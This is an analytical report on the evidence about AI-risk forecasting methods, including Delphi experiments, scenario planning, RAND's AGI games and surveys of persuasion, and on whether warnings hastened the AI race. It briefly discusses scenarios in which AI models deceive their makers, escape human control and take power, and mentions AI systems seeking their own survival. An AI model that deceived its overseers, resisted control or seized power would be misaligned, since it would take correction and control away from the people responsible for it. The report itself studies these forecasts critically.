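Nobody can yet score the forecasts that worry leaders most. The scenario's fatal ending is still in the future. It also depends on models going from hiding mistakes to deceiving their makers and taking power as they become far more capable, and no experiment has tested that step. Mowshowitz reports that Paul Christiano warned in November 2026 that AI could take over within six to twelve months. The warning gave no probability, so a year without a takeover would neither confirm nor refute it.

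Some forecasts may never be tested. Lifland and colleagues predict that a superhuman AI researcher will arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows development, but they also ask governments and companies to slow it. If they do, nobody will be able to check the forecast against what happened.

Gordon and Helmer had considered this problem in 1964, after one of their panellists objected that publishing a probability could change it. They answered that an honest forecast was still possible. Suppose a disaster has a 30 per cent chance if nobody publishes a forecast, and each percentage point in a published forecast leads people to take precautions that cut the chance by half a point. Publishing 30 per cent would cut the chance to 15 per cent, but a forecast of 20 per cent would be accurate, because it would cut the chance by 10 points, to 20 per cent.

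The example also shows that accuracy can conflict with usefulness, because the inaccurate forecast leaves the world safer. To find an accurate figure, a forecaster has to know how strongly leaders will react. The responses in Washington and London since 2023 suggest that this is about as hard to predict as the technology.

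## Do the methods improve the judgment of people who use them?

Forecasts that turn out wrong can still be useful if the people who make or study them end up with better judgment. Researchers have tested whether some of the methods foresight institutions use have this effect. The Delphi method makes a group's estimates slightly more accurate, but it increases agreement much faster than accuracy. Scenarios draw attention to neglected possibilities but can also make unlikely ones seem probable. RAND's published reports on its AGI games include no controlled test. Arguments about AI risk seem to change newcomers' views more than those of people who already know the subject.

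### Testing Delphi on students

Norman Dalkey, who had developed Delphi with Helmer, began a large series of tests at RAND in 1968. *The Delphi Method* (Dalkey, 1969) describes how paid students at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) answered questions such as how many telephones Africa had in 1965. The students didn't know the answers but could make informed guesses, and the researchers could look up the correct answers. After the first round, each student saw the group's median and quartiles and answered again.

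The group's median moved closer to the truth on 89 questions, moved further away on 51, and stayed the same on 80.

Some of this improvement requires no new thinking. Dalkey noticed that students who kept their first answers tended to be more accurate than those who changed them. Suppose the true figure is 100, six people guess 120 and keep that answer, and four people guess 300. The group's average is 192. If the four move halfway towards that average, to 246, the new average is about 170. The estimate improves only because the people who were most wrong were also the most willing to change their answers.

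Students' knowledge also affected how much they changed their answers. Among students whose first answers were equally far from the median, those further from the truth changed their answers more, so some of them must have known more than their first answers showed. But distance from the median had a much stronger effect than distance from the truth.

The usual alternative to Delphi is an ordinary meeting. In one experiment, two groups of five people each answered 20 questions, half by questionnaire and half by discussion. The questionnaires produced the better answer on 13 questions and the discussions on seven, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

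Dalkey's team also had one group, but not another, explain its unusual answers, as Helmer's panels did. The explanations did not improve accuracy. Almanac questions are a poor test of this step, though, because a student guessing the number of telephones in Africa has few arguments to offer, whereas an engineer forecasting driverless lorries may know something that would change a colleague's mind.

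Guessing a number that is already in an almanac also differs from forecasting. For *Comparison of Group Judgment Techniques with Short-Range Predictions and Almanac Questions*, Dalkey and Brown (1971) therefore asked 151 students about demographic, economic and political events up to about six months ahead. The study used eight groups and 40 questions, 32 of which later had usable answers.

| Effect of feedback on the group's median | Almanac questions | Short-range predictions |
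|---|---|---|
| Became more accurate | 36% | 35% |
| Stayed the same | 39% | 54% |
| Became less accurate | 25% | 11% |

Feedback harmed the predictions less than it harmed the almanac answers, but it still improved them only slightly. In the groups that gave a single figure for each prediction, the typical median was wrong by a factor of about 2.7 before feedback and 2.6 after.

Meanwhile the students' answers moved much closer together. On 29 of the 32 questions the error grew relative to the spread of answers, typically by a factor of 1.8. Dalkey and Brown called this "overconvergence". Suppose the truth is 130 and the first answers run from 80 to 120, with a median of 100. After a typical change, the second answers might run from 90 to 112, with a median of 101. The estimate is barely better, but an official who treats the range as a margin of error would now be much more misled.

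The more the first-round answers differed, the larger the group's error tended to be, with a correlation of 0.63 for the predictions. A minister who commissions a Delphi study should therefore ask for the first-round answers as well as the final ones.

### Agreement without accuracy

Harold Sackman, another RAND researcher, attacked the method in *Delphi Assessment* (1974), a report that the Air Force also paid for. He drew on about 150 Delphi studies and related works and recommended that governments and companies stop using conventional Delphi until somebody had validated it. He mainly objected that its users mistake agreement for accuracy. He argued that showing people the median in effect gives them the "correct" answer, and that anyone who holds out risks causing another tedious round of the same questions.

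Sackman compared this to an experiment by the psychologist Muzafer Sherif. In a completely dark room, a fixed point of light seems to move. People who watch it alone give very different estimates of how far it moves. When they hear one another's estimates, they soon agree, although the light hasn't moved.

Sackman's other example was a 1930s study in which a researcher named McGregor asked 246 people to predict the membership of the American Communist Party, which was about 35,000. The middle half of their guesses ran from 100,000 to 1,000,000. McGregor then gave them past membership figures that were five times too high, and the middle half of their new guesses ran from 160,000 to 180,000. Anyone who saw only the new guesses would have taken their close agreement as a sign that the group was well informed.

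The comparison is not quite fair to Delphi, because McGregor supplied the false figure, while a Delphi median comes from the panel. If the members know something about the subject, moving towards their median will often help, as it did in Dalkey's experiments. Sackman replied that Dalkey's comparison with meetings was biased because the team had picked discussion leaders at random. He also cited a study of software projects in which groups that met face to face made substantially better estimates than Delphi groups.

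Sackman had a stronger case when he criticized how little effort went into the answers. As a panellist in a Canadian study of home communications, he timed himself and answered 207 questions in 65 minutes, or about 19 seconds each. Later rounds can bring such quick answers closer together without anyone thinking harder about them. One of Helmer's early panels, with seven members, agreed after four rounds that Adlai Stevenson would win the 1952 presidential election, which Dwight Eisenhower won easily.

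Sackman conceded that he had suggested, but not proved, that most Delphi results were unreliable. Gene Rowe and George Wright reviewed later experiments in 1999 and found that most comparisons favoured Delphi over both ordinary meetings and a simple average of first answers. These results are compatible with Sackman's charge, because a Delphi panel can become more accurate when its members know something relevant, but they tend to agree even when they know nothing relevant. Experiments with students on questions that resolve within months can't show how much the members of RAND's 1964 panels knew about the year 2000.

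### Why detail persuades

Scenarios carry a different risk, which psychologists call the conjunction error. People often judge two events together to be more likely than one of them alone, which can't be true.

The essay *Conjunction Fallacy* describes how Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman tested 115 professional analysts for this error at an international congress on forecasting in July 1982. The analysts worked for companies, universities and research institutes. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. Another group estimated the chance of both a Russian invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The second estimate should have been lower, because the scenario also included an invasion. Instead, it averaged 0.47 per cent, compared with 0.14 per cent for the suspension alone.

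*Burdensome Details*, a companion essay, warns that futurists might produce detailed histories of the future that people find far too plausible. By the same arithmetic, a ten-step plot is about 11 per cent likely if each step has an 80 per cent chance. Each step would need about a 93 per cent chance for the whole plot to be as likely as not.

These figures are for one exact sequence of events. The outcome can be much more likely than that sequence, because other sequences may also lead to it. A critic can therefore show that every step of *AI 2027* is unlikely to happen as written without showing that the danger at the end is equally unlikely.

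Another objection is that each analyst saw only one statement, so no analyst gave contradictory answers. The mention of Poland may have reminded the second group of a way for relations to break down that the first group had not considered. If so, the first group's mistake was a lack of imagination, which is what scenario planners say they correct.

As Collins explains in *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer argued that the wording of such questions causes many of these errors, which disappear when researchers ask about frequencies instead of probabilities. A planner could therefore ask in how many of 1,000 possible futures relations break down, and then in how many of those Russia has also invaded Poland. People can see that the second number can't be larger than the first. This precaution takes little effort, but it's hard to apply to a long scenario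 whose writers have given no odds for any step.

### What scenario planning does to confidence

Scenario planners reply that they want to widen people's thinking, not to estimate probabilities. Paul Schoemaker, who had worked with Shell's planners, tested this idea in the *Strategic Management Journal* in 1993. Management students gave ranges for uncertain quantities before and after they built scenarios, and their ranges generally became wider. For example, a manager who feels sure that oil will cost between $70 and $90 a barrel might widen the range to between $50 and $120 after writing one story about a war and another about a glut.

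Schoemaker argued that scenarios use one bias to correct another. Detail makes a neglected future feel believable, which offsets people's usual overconfidence. This helps if the ranges they first estimated were too narrow, as they usually are. But wider ranges are not always better, because a manager can become too uncertain to decide anything.

In a 2015 study in the same journal, Shardul Phadnis and colleagues asked professionals with expertise in freight transport to judge long-term infrastructure investments before and after working with scenarios. The experts did not become consistently less confident. They tended to rate an investment higher after a scenario in which it would be useful and lower after one in which it would not. Those who had considered several scenarios came to prefer more flexible investments.

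For *Expert Political Judgment* (2005), Philip Tetlock had specialists on Canada and Japan work through detailed scenarios. They raised their probability estimates for so many different outcomes that the totals exceeded 100 per cent. Open-minded experts, who were normally better forecasters, were especially prone to this. A minister who reads four vivid futures and gives each a 40 per cent chance has made the same mistake, and will probably overspend on preparing for some of them.

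The results partly support the planners' reply. Scenarios can lead people to consider more outcomes and choose more flexible plans, which may help their decisions work even when a forecast is wrong. But scenarios do not reliably make people's probability estimates more accurate, and a single scenario tends to shift opinion towards the outcome it describes. Officials can guard against both problems by reading several scenarios and then writing down probabilities that add up to 100 per cent.

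### RAND's games about AGI

By October 2025, RAND had run its "Day After AGI" exercise 52 times, using nine scenarios. Rich Girven, one of the researchers, counted more than 1,400 hours of play and described the aim as "not prediction but preparedness". RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now reports hundreds of simulations.

*Infinite Potential—Insights from the Two Moonshots Scenario* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six runs of a game in which American intelligence agencies report that China will spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. An American company then says it has already reached AGI and asks the government for help. Players who worried most about falling behind China wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Players who worried most about safety were willing to give up some of the American lead to reach an understanding with China. Many players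 also favoured more investment and looser energy regulations for AI companies. The game seems to have done more to reveal what the players already valued than to bring them to a common view.

Another scenario begins with the accidental release of a virus that AI helped create. The virus causes a pandemic while governments and other groups race to acquire similar weapons. *Infinite Potential—Insights from the Viral Uplift Scenario* (Shenk, Chessen and colleagues, 2026) reports on ten runs with 119 participants. The players' highest priority was better biological surveillance and early warning. They disagreed about whether AI had transformed the biological threat or only increased it, and about whether to restrict AI models or pursue the people who might misuse them.

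Players in both games asked for faster ways to find out what was happening, either by checking a company's claims or by detecting a disease. The players in Smith and colleagues' game about the cyberattack on Los Angeles also asked for faster ways to find out what was happening. Such requests are useful to a government because it can check whether it has the capability without knowing how likely the crisis is.

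The reports don't show that the players' judgment improved. Players in a pandemic game will naturally ask for disease surveillance, but they might have asked for it after a two-hour briefing too. Without a comparison group, nobody can separate the game's effect from that of spending two hours on the subject. RAND also has not reported whether players still held the same views six months later or changed any budget or plan.

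Girven writes that the games show how "decision quality changes" as technology speeds up. To measure that, RAND would need a standard for a good decision that doesn't depend on the scenario, because the designers decide what happens next. RAND made a similar objection to the war games that reassured officials in the 1950s.

### One evening at Harvard

On 11 March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gave a talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him for about 35 minutes and raised counterarguments. The audience asked questions at the end.

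*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares surveys that 89 people completed before and after the event. The survey asked for the chance that AI would cause human extinction or permanently disempower humanity if companies developed it largely unimpeded. The average answer rose from 50.5 to 56.9 per cent, and 54 of the 89 people gave the same answer both times. The median rose from the 40–60 per cent band to the 60–80 per cent band, which makes the change look bigger than it was.

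| How much people already knew about the argument | Number | Raised their estimate | Lowered it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

Newcomers also gained the most confidence in their answers. Many officials know as little about AI risk as the newcomers did, so an hour with a persuasive speaker might change their minds, but the survey can't show whether their new views would be more accurate.

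The audience had chosen to attend a talk about AI killing everyone, and its median estimate before the talk was about 50 per cent. The median answer to a similar question in a large 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent. About half of the roughly 180 people present did not complete both surveys, and those who did may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker. Soares, who gave the talk, also co-wrote the study. Kestin and Soares acknowledge most of these problems, including that one event with one speaker may not represent others.

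### Experts who read a warning

In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, Severin Field (2025) surveyed 111 people with training or experience in machine learning and randomly assigned each of them one of four short readings. Three were warnings, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell, the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner and Bill Joy, whose essay was then 25 years old. The fourth, used for comparison, was an ordinary news article about AI that did not mention AGI or extinction.

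The experts became slightly more concerned after reading, but the change was too small for Field to attribute to the readings. The warnings may have had little effect, or the survey may have been too small to detect an effect. Only 87 people continued past the reading, about 22 for each text. Field also measured their views immediately after the reading, so even a clear change might have disappeared within a week.

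Random assignment made the four groups comparable, but the sample may still have been unrepresentative. Field emailed 1,090 people and about one in ten replied, and experts who already cared about AI safety may have been more willing to answer. Most of the safety researchers who took part came from a fellowship programme that Field belonged to.

Field also found that the experts who knew least about AI safety were the least worried. Sixty-three per cent had never heard of "instrumental convergence" or had only heard the name. This is the tendency of systems with very different goals to seek the same things along the way, such as their own survival. Field suggests that scepticism may come from unfamiliarity, but worry could also lead people to read about the subject. If unfamiliarity were the main cause, the warnings should have had a clearer effect on the people who knew least. A larger version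 of the experiment could test this.

### Months of argument

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament gave people far more time to change one another's minds. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasts, ran it from June to October 2022 with 169 experts and superforecasters. Participants first made forecasts alone, then discussed them within their own group, and then the organisers brought the two groups together. The organisers offered money for persuasive arguments as well as accuracy, and participants typically spent dozens of hours on the tournament, according to *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023).

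Few participants changed their minds. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction from any cause by 2100 at 6 per cent, and the median superforecaster put it at 1 per cent. The two groups disagreed most about AI.

*Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) suggests that participants looked for evidence confirming what they already believed, because no result in their lifetimes was likely to embarrass them. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, and they overestimated how worried the others were. Some participants gave more ordinary explanations in comments on the announcement. They said they had to read other people's hasty notes, and that replies could take more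 than a week, by which time one participant had forgotten the original question.

Self-selection may have made participants harder to persuade. About 42 per cent of the experts had attended an effective altruism meeting, compared with 9 per cent of the superforecasters. Half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. Experts who stay for months to argue about human extinction probably care about it more than most of their colleagues do. The tournament is therefore weak evidence about how a minister with no settled view would react.

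A smaller project in 2023 brought together 11 people who were worried about AI and 11 sceptics. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that the worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20 per cent, and the sceptics at 0.12 per cent. Long discussions hardly changed either estimate. The organisers had chosen people who strongly disagreed. That was a sensible way to find the roots of the dispute, but the result is weak evidence of how people with views in between respond.

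The wording of a question can affect people's estimates more than any argument. In a related survey of the public, estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when the researchers asked for odds, such as one in a million, instead of percentages. Someone who answers "1 per cent" may only mean "very unlikely". A rise from 1 to 2 per cent in a study may therefore reflect how people use the scale rather than what they expect to happen.

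By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* found no relationship between people's accuracy on these questions and their views on long-term risk. Individual forecasters did no better than a simple rule that continued the current trend. The median of everyone's forecasts was substantially more accurate, which agrees with Dalkey's finding that larger groups made better estimates even before they received feedback. Averaging many independent forecasts is probably more useful to a leader than watching the forecasters argue.

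### An experiment on officials

None of these studies measured how officials' judgment changed over time. An experiment to measure this would recruit officials who agreed to take part before knowing what they would be doing, then randomly assign them to four groups. One group would play an AGI game, one would work through a set of scenarios, one would take part in a Delphi panel, and one would spend the same two hours on an ordinary briefing with the same facts. The officials would need to come from departments such as health and transport as well as from those already working on AI.

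The researchers would also vary the scenario, so that half of the players faced an AI that escapes human control and the other half faced one that performs worse than its makers expected and leaves the government with useless contracts. If each group came to expect the future it had played, the game would have changed their beliefs without improving their judgment.

Before the session, immediately afterwards and a year later, every official would give probabilities for about thirty questions due to be settled within that year, such as whether a model will pass a particular test or cause a reportable accident. They would also divide an imaginary budget among several dangers, including some unrelated to AI. The researchers could then score the forecasts and check how well each budget would have worked under different outcomes. For questions that nobody can score in time, *Improving judgments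 of existential risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes testing how well people predict other forecasters' judgments. That would at least show whether officials understood the opposing side. With consent, the researchers would also look for changes in the officials' real budgets and plans.

The experiment would need about 600 officials, roughly 150 in each of four groups, to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a modest improvement of about a third of a standard deviation. It would need more if players in the same game strongly influenced one another. RAND's first 52 games filled about 700 places, but only a third of the players in the four games about the cyberattack were current or former officials.

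## Did the warnings speed up the AI race or crowd out other risks?

A warning can improve one leader's judgment and still do harm if rivals respond by hurrying or if people start to neglect other dangers. Fear of superintelligence, and of Google controlling it, helped create OpenAI, and concern about safety helped create Anthropic, so the warnings added competitors to the race. Commercial rewards and rivalry with China would probably have caused a race even without the warnings. There is little evidence that warnings about extinction make people care less about AI's present harms, but researchers have mostly measured people's opinions rather than how budgets are spent.

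### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, two mathematicians at RAND, devised the prisoner's dilemma in 1950. The name comes from a story about two arrested partners in crime. Each does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if they keep quiet than if they betray each other. According to RAND's *The Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (2025), the United States and China could face the same problem, because each may fear that slowing down would give the other a decisive edge.

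Suppose two AI developers, A and B, can each either race or take time over safety. Each cell of the table shows A's payoff first and B's second, using invented numbers.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | 0, 8 |
| A races | 8, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A gets 8 by racing and 6 by being careful. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by being careful. Both therefore race whatever the other does, and each gets 2 instead of the 6 they would have gotten if both had been careful.

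Now suppose both believe that if either races, there is a 20 per cent chance of a catastrophe that lowers each one's payoff by 20. Each one's expected payoff then falls by 0.2 × 20 = 4 unless both are careful.

| | B is careful | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 6, 6 | −4, 4 |
| A races | 4, −4 | −2, −2 |

A now prefers to be careful if B is careful. If B races, A still prefers to race, because A's restraint would not remove the danger. A's choice therefore depends on how much it trusts B to be careful. If p is the chance that B will be careful, A expects 6p − 4(1 − p) from being careful and 4p − 2(1 − p) from racing, so being careful is better only if p is above one half. If the chance of catastrophe is 40 per cent, p only has to be above one quarter.

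A warning can therefore encourage restraint by making the danger seem greater, but it can also make the prize seem greater. Suppose a developer reads about superintelligence and decides that winning alone would be worth 12 instead of 8, before counting the danger. With a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe, racing alone is then worth 8, which is more than the 6 from mutual restraint, and the prisoner's dilemma returns. Most accounts of superintelligence describe it as both enormously powerful and dangerous to whoever builds it. Vance, for example, read *AI 2027* and still worried about falling behind China. The players in RAND's games were similarly divided.

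Flood and Dresher had two colleagues play an early version of the prisoner's dilemma 100 times in a row, and both players cooperated in 60 of the rounds. Repetition lets players reward and punish each other. A developer who thinks the first superintelligence will end the competition expects only one round and so has less reason to cooperate.

### How fear of Google helped to create OpenAI

In February 2015, Altman warned about superhuman AI in *Machine intelligence, part 1*, the blog post that praised Bostrom's book, and three months later he proposed building such AI.

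In an email to Musk on 25 May 2015, collected in *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)*, Altman wrote that humanity almost definitely couldn't be stopped from developing AI. If it was going to happen anyway, he thought it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and he suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". In the game's terms, he put the chance that everyone else would hold back at close to zero.

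The founders also expressed concern about safety in these private messages. In June Altman called safety "a first-class requirement", and in November he proposed requiring board approval to release any technology that might endanger humanity. But rivalry drove many of the practical decisions. Musk wanted to announce $1 billion in funding, because $100 million would sound hopeless beside what Google and Facebook were spending. On launch day in December, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to OpenAI's recruits, and asked to raise everyone's pay by $100,000 to $200,000 a year. Two months later Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

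The emails are better evidence than later recollections, although OpenAI published some of them to defend itself and may have left out others. Musk told a court in April 2026 that OpenAI existed because of his quarrel with Larry Page (Roytburg, 2026, *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*), but the May email suggests that the plan for a new laboratory came from Altman. Musk also testified that Google had all the money, computers and talent for AI at the time (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), and this explanation fits the emails better.

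The founders soon had the same worry about one another. In 2017 Sutskever and Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote to Musk that the structure under discussion could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's legal battle with Elon Musk reveals internal turmoil*. Musk later argued in an email, quoted by Fortune (2024), that OpenAI could hope to match Google only by joining his car company, Tesla. He left in 2018, and OpenAI created a for-profit company the next year. When Musk sued, OpenAI's lawyer told the jury that it had needed the company to buy computing power and pay scientists so that it could compete with DeepMind, according to Arab News' *Musk testifies at OpenAI trial it's not OK to 'loot a charity'*. In May 2026 the jury found that Musk had sued too late, so it did not decide whether OpenAI had abandoned its founding mission, Michigan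 Public (2026) reported.

Scott Alexander, who later helped write *AI 2027*, warned at once that OpenAI might increase the danger. In *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), he compared its plan to spread AI widely to sending every household instructions for a nuclear bomb. Somebody sent the essay to Musk in January 2016. According to *OpenAI Email Archives*, Sutskever replied that it would make sense to become less open as the company got closer to building AI, and that sharing research meanwhile helped with recruitment. Musk answered "Yup". Neither discussed whether starting another laboratory would make Google hurry.

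### Anthropic's reasons for joining the race

A group of OpenAI employees left to found Anthropic in 2021. Anthropic explained in *Core views on AI safety* (2023) that its founders expected AI to matter as much as the industrial and scientific revolutions, perhaps within a decade, but were not confident that it would go well. A public statement by a company with a product to sell is weaker evidence than a private email, but Anthropic's early funding supports this account. Jaan Tallinn, whom Yudkowsky's essays had convinced of the danger, led the first investment round of $124 million.

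Anthropic argues that somebody will build powerful AI anyway, so safety-minded people should be among the leaders, where they can study the most capable models and influence other companies. Altman made a similar argument in 2015. Anthropic showed some restraint at first. It had trained an early version of its model Claude by mid-2022 but did not release it to the public until March 2023, after ChatGPT. Soon afterwards, according to an investor pitch obtained by the news site TechCrunch, it predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be too far ahead for anyone to catch up, which gave investors who believed it a strong reason to fund a race.

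The prospectus that Anthropic published in October 2026 contains both messages. In it, the company warns that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. Companies list risks in a prospectus partly to protect themselves from lawsuits, so this warning is weak evidence of what the founders believe. Their conditions for slowing down are better evidence. As Mowshowitz (2026) reads the document in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Anthropic will admit outside evaluators on its own but will slow development only if the whole industry does. It also expects to lose to its rivals unless its AI helps to build better AI. A developer in the second table behaves the same way when it doesn't trust the others.

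### "Situational Awareness" in Washington

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published a long essay called "Situational Awareness" in June 2024. It extrapolated growth in the computing power used to train leading models and in the efficiency of the methods, each of which was rising about threefold a year. Together they gave roughly a tenfold gain each year and a 10,000-fold gain in four years, similar to the gain from the barely coherent GPT-2 to GPT-4. Aschenbrenner concluded that AGI by 2027 was "strikingly plausible", and that it might then automate AI research and produce superintelligence within about a year.

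Aschenbrenner took the danger of losing control of AI seriously, but his essay's main advice was to win the race. He argued that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that China could steal them, and that the United States needed a clear lead so it could slow down for safety at the critical moment. He expected the government to take charge of AI development by 2027 or 2028. A large lead would give a country time to be careful, but only one country can have it, and each country's attempt to get it gives the other a reason to hurry. Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund that would profit if AI grew as he predicted.

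The essay had readers close to power, including Ivanka Trump, who recommended it publicly in September 2024. That November, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, made a "Manhattan Project-like program" to acquire AGI the first recommendation in its report. The timing suggests that the essay influenced the commission. But Altman had already made the Manhattan Project comparison in a 2015 email, and Congress had set up the commission to study the threat from China, so it may have made the recommendation without the essay. Drafts of the report and staff correspondence could show whether anyone relied on it.

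The Trump administration put "Winning the Race" in the title of its AI Action Plan in July 2025 but left private companies to build AI. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang had similar expectations about superintelligence but drew the opposite lesson. In March 2025 they argued that an American Manhattan Project to build it would probably provoke China to retaliate or sabotage the project.

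### Would there have been a race anyway?

Companies were competing over AI before most executives had heard of superintelligence. In December 2012 Google, Microsoft, Baidu and DeepMind bid against each other for a tiny company founded by Geoffrey Hinton and two students, and Google won with $44 million. Facebook opened its own AI laboratory a year later. By February 2016 Facebook was paying one researcher $800,000 a year, mostly in stock, according to a list of salaries in *OpenAI Email Archives*. Researchers at Google invented the transformer, the design behind ChatGPT, in 2017.

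Governments had their own reasons to compete. China announced in 2017 that it would lead the world in AI by 2030, after a DeepMind program had beaten the best players of the board game Go. The United States restricted sales of advanced chips to China in October 2022, before ChatGPT was released and 20 months before Aschenbrenner's essay.

These causes were partly connected to the futurists. DeepMind had found its first major investor through their circle, and an official from CSET helped design the chip restrictions. But people would want more profitable search engines and better weapons even without a theory of superintelligence.

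The warnings more plausibly affected who raced and how fast. Google demonstrated a chatbot called LaMDA in May 2021 but did not offer it to the public. It released a competing product less than four months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Without OpenAI, the public competition over chatbots might have started a year or two later, although another company could have taken OpenAI's place.

Researchers could measure how much the warnings sped up the race by comparing OpenAI and DeepMind with companies whose leaders had little contact with the warnings, such as Facebook and Baidu. If these companies increased their spending at the same times and by similar proportions, commercial rewards would probably explain most of the race. Board papers could also show whether Google released its chatbot early because of OpenAI. A Chinese budget request that cited the American commission's proposal would be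 direct evidence that talk of a race helped cause it.

### Do people who fear extinction worry less about present harms?

In a 2023 editorial, *Nature* urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and discuss the risks AI already posed. *Big bang, low bar*, an essay on how the public debates risk, quotes the editorial's complaint that "fearmongering narratives about existential risks are not constructive". The complaint depends on the testable assumption that concern about one kind of risk reduces concern about the other.

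In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether warnings about existential risk distract people from AI's present harms. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five short news items about existential risks, present harms such as bias and misinformation, or AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. All participants then rated what AI was capable of causing, how likely various outcomes were within ten years, and how much those outcomes would matter. The table shows how the existential news items changed the ratings.

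| Rating | February 2024 | May 2024 | June 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | Not asked | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | Not asked | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | Not asked | −0.42 | +0.11 |

The warnings made people more worried about existential harm and, if anything, slightly more worried about AI's capability to do immediate harm. The fall of 0.42 is the only result that supports the critics. It narrowly missed statistical significance after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for testing several hypotheses, and it did not recur in the larger third experiment. Participants in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

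These results are good evidence against a simple version of the distraction argument. But participants could raise one rating without lowering another, whereas a minister who spends an hour on extinction has an hour less for biased hiring software. The experiments also measured reactions to a few headlines immediately after people read them, so they could not show the effects of years of advice from the same organisations.

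Warnings about extinction may not hold public attention well. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that these warnings have failed to mobilise people for long, and that concern rises more when campaigners talk about jobs, relationships and mental health. The researchers work for organisations that want to influence public opinion on AI, so they have a practical reason to find out which messages work, but also an interest in the campaigns they recommend.

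### What local officials thought before and after ChatGPT

*Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports surveys of 524 elected officials from American counties, towns and townships in spring 2022 and another 504 a year later. ChatGPT came out between the two surveys, and the second coincided with the public statement that AI might cause extinction. If the new alarm had crowded out ordinary concerns, support for measures against present harms should have fallen.

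Officials' support for addressing other AI risks did not fall detectably. Across both years, 80 per cent favoured stricter data privacy rules, 76 per cent favoured retraining for workers and 52 per cent favoured checking hiring systems for bias. Support for government regulation of AI in general rose from 56 to 74 per cent, and among Republicans from 43 to 68 per cent.

The evidence is less clear on whether officials became more worried. In their main analysis, Hatz and colleagues found no significant change in the effects officials expected AI to have between 2025 and 2050, but they counted "I don't know" as a neutral answer. When they estimated those answers statistically instead, officials in 2023 expected fewer benefits overall and more harm to the country. On a separate question about AI's overall effect up to 2100, the share expecting a negative effect rose from 35 to 55 per cent.

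Hatz and colleagues also tried to make officials think further ahead by reminding half of them that some children born today may live until 2100. The reminder had no significant effect on their answers. But thinking about the distant future is different from reading a warning, and the researchers can't use the survey to separate the effect of the warnings from that of ChatGPT. Each survey also used a different sample, so they could not track changes in individual officials' views. The Long-Term Future Fund, a grant-maker close to effective altruism, paid for the data.

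### Sweden's opinion pages

Newspaper space is limited, so warnings about extinction could crowd out other subjects. For *Setting the AI Agenda* (2024), Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues searched leading Swedish newspapers for opinion articles published between 2000 and October 2023 and found 74 mainly about AI. They classified 31 as warnings about concrete, short-term risks and 11 as warnings about long-term or existential ones. The other 32 did not make risk a central argument.

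After ChatGPT's release, articles about both short-term and long-term risks became more common, but those about short-term risks increased more. No politician or computer scientist wrote any of the 11 long-term warnings. Most came from academics in fields such as mathematics, economics and philosophy, and one mathematician wrote four of them.

Warnings about long-term risks may even have drawn attention to present harms by provoking replies. On 18 February 2023, *Göteborgs-Posten* printed an article accusing leading AI companies of playing Russian roulette. Six days later it printed a piece co-written by one of the study's researchers, titled "Scaremongering about AI hides the real problems" (in translation). The study covers only 74 articles from one country, so it can't show how many pieces about short-term risks would have appeared if nobody had mentioned extinction.

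### Where leaders rank AI

Each year, the World Economic Forum, which hosts the Davos meeting of political and business leaders, surveys people from business, government, universities and civil society about global dangers. It has listed "adverse outcomes of AI technologies" as a separate risk since its 2024 report.

| Report | AI's rank over two years | AI's rank over ten years |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 29th | 6th |
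| 2025 | 31st | 6th |
| 2026 | 30th | 5th |

In the World Economic Forum's *Global Risks Report 2026* (2026), AI rose further between the short-term and long-term lists than any of the other 32 risks. The respondents, who answered in 2025, before the advances of 2026, evidently regarded AI as a serious problem for later. When the Forum asked them about the danger for 2026 itself, 4 per cent chose AI, which put it eighth.

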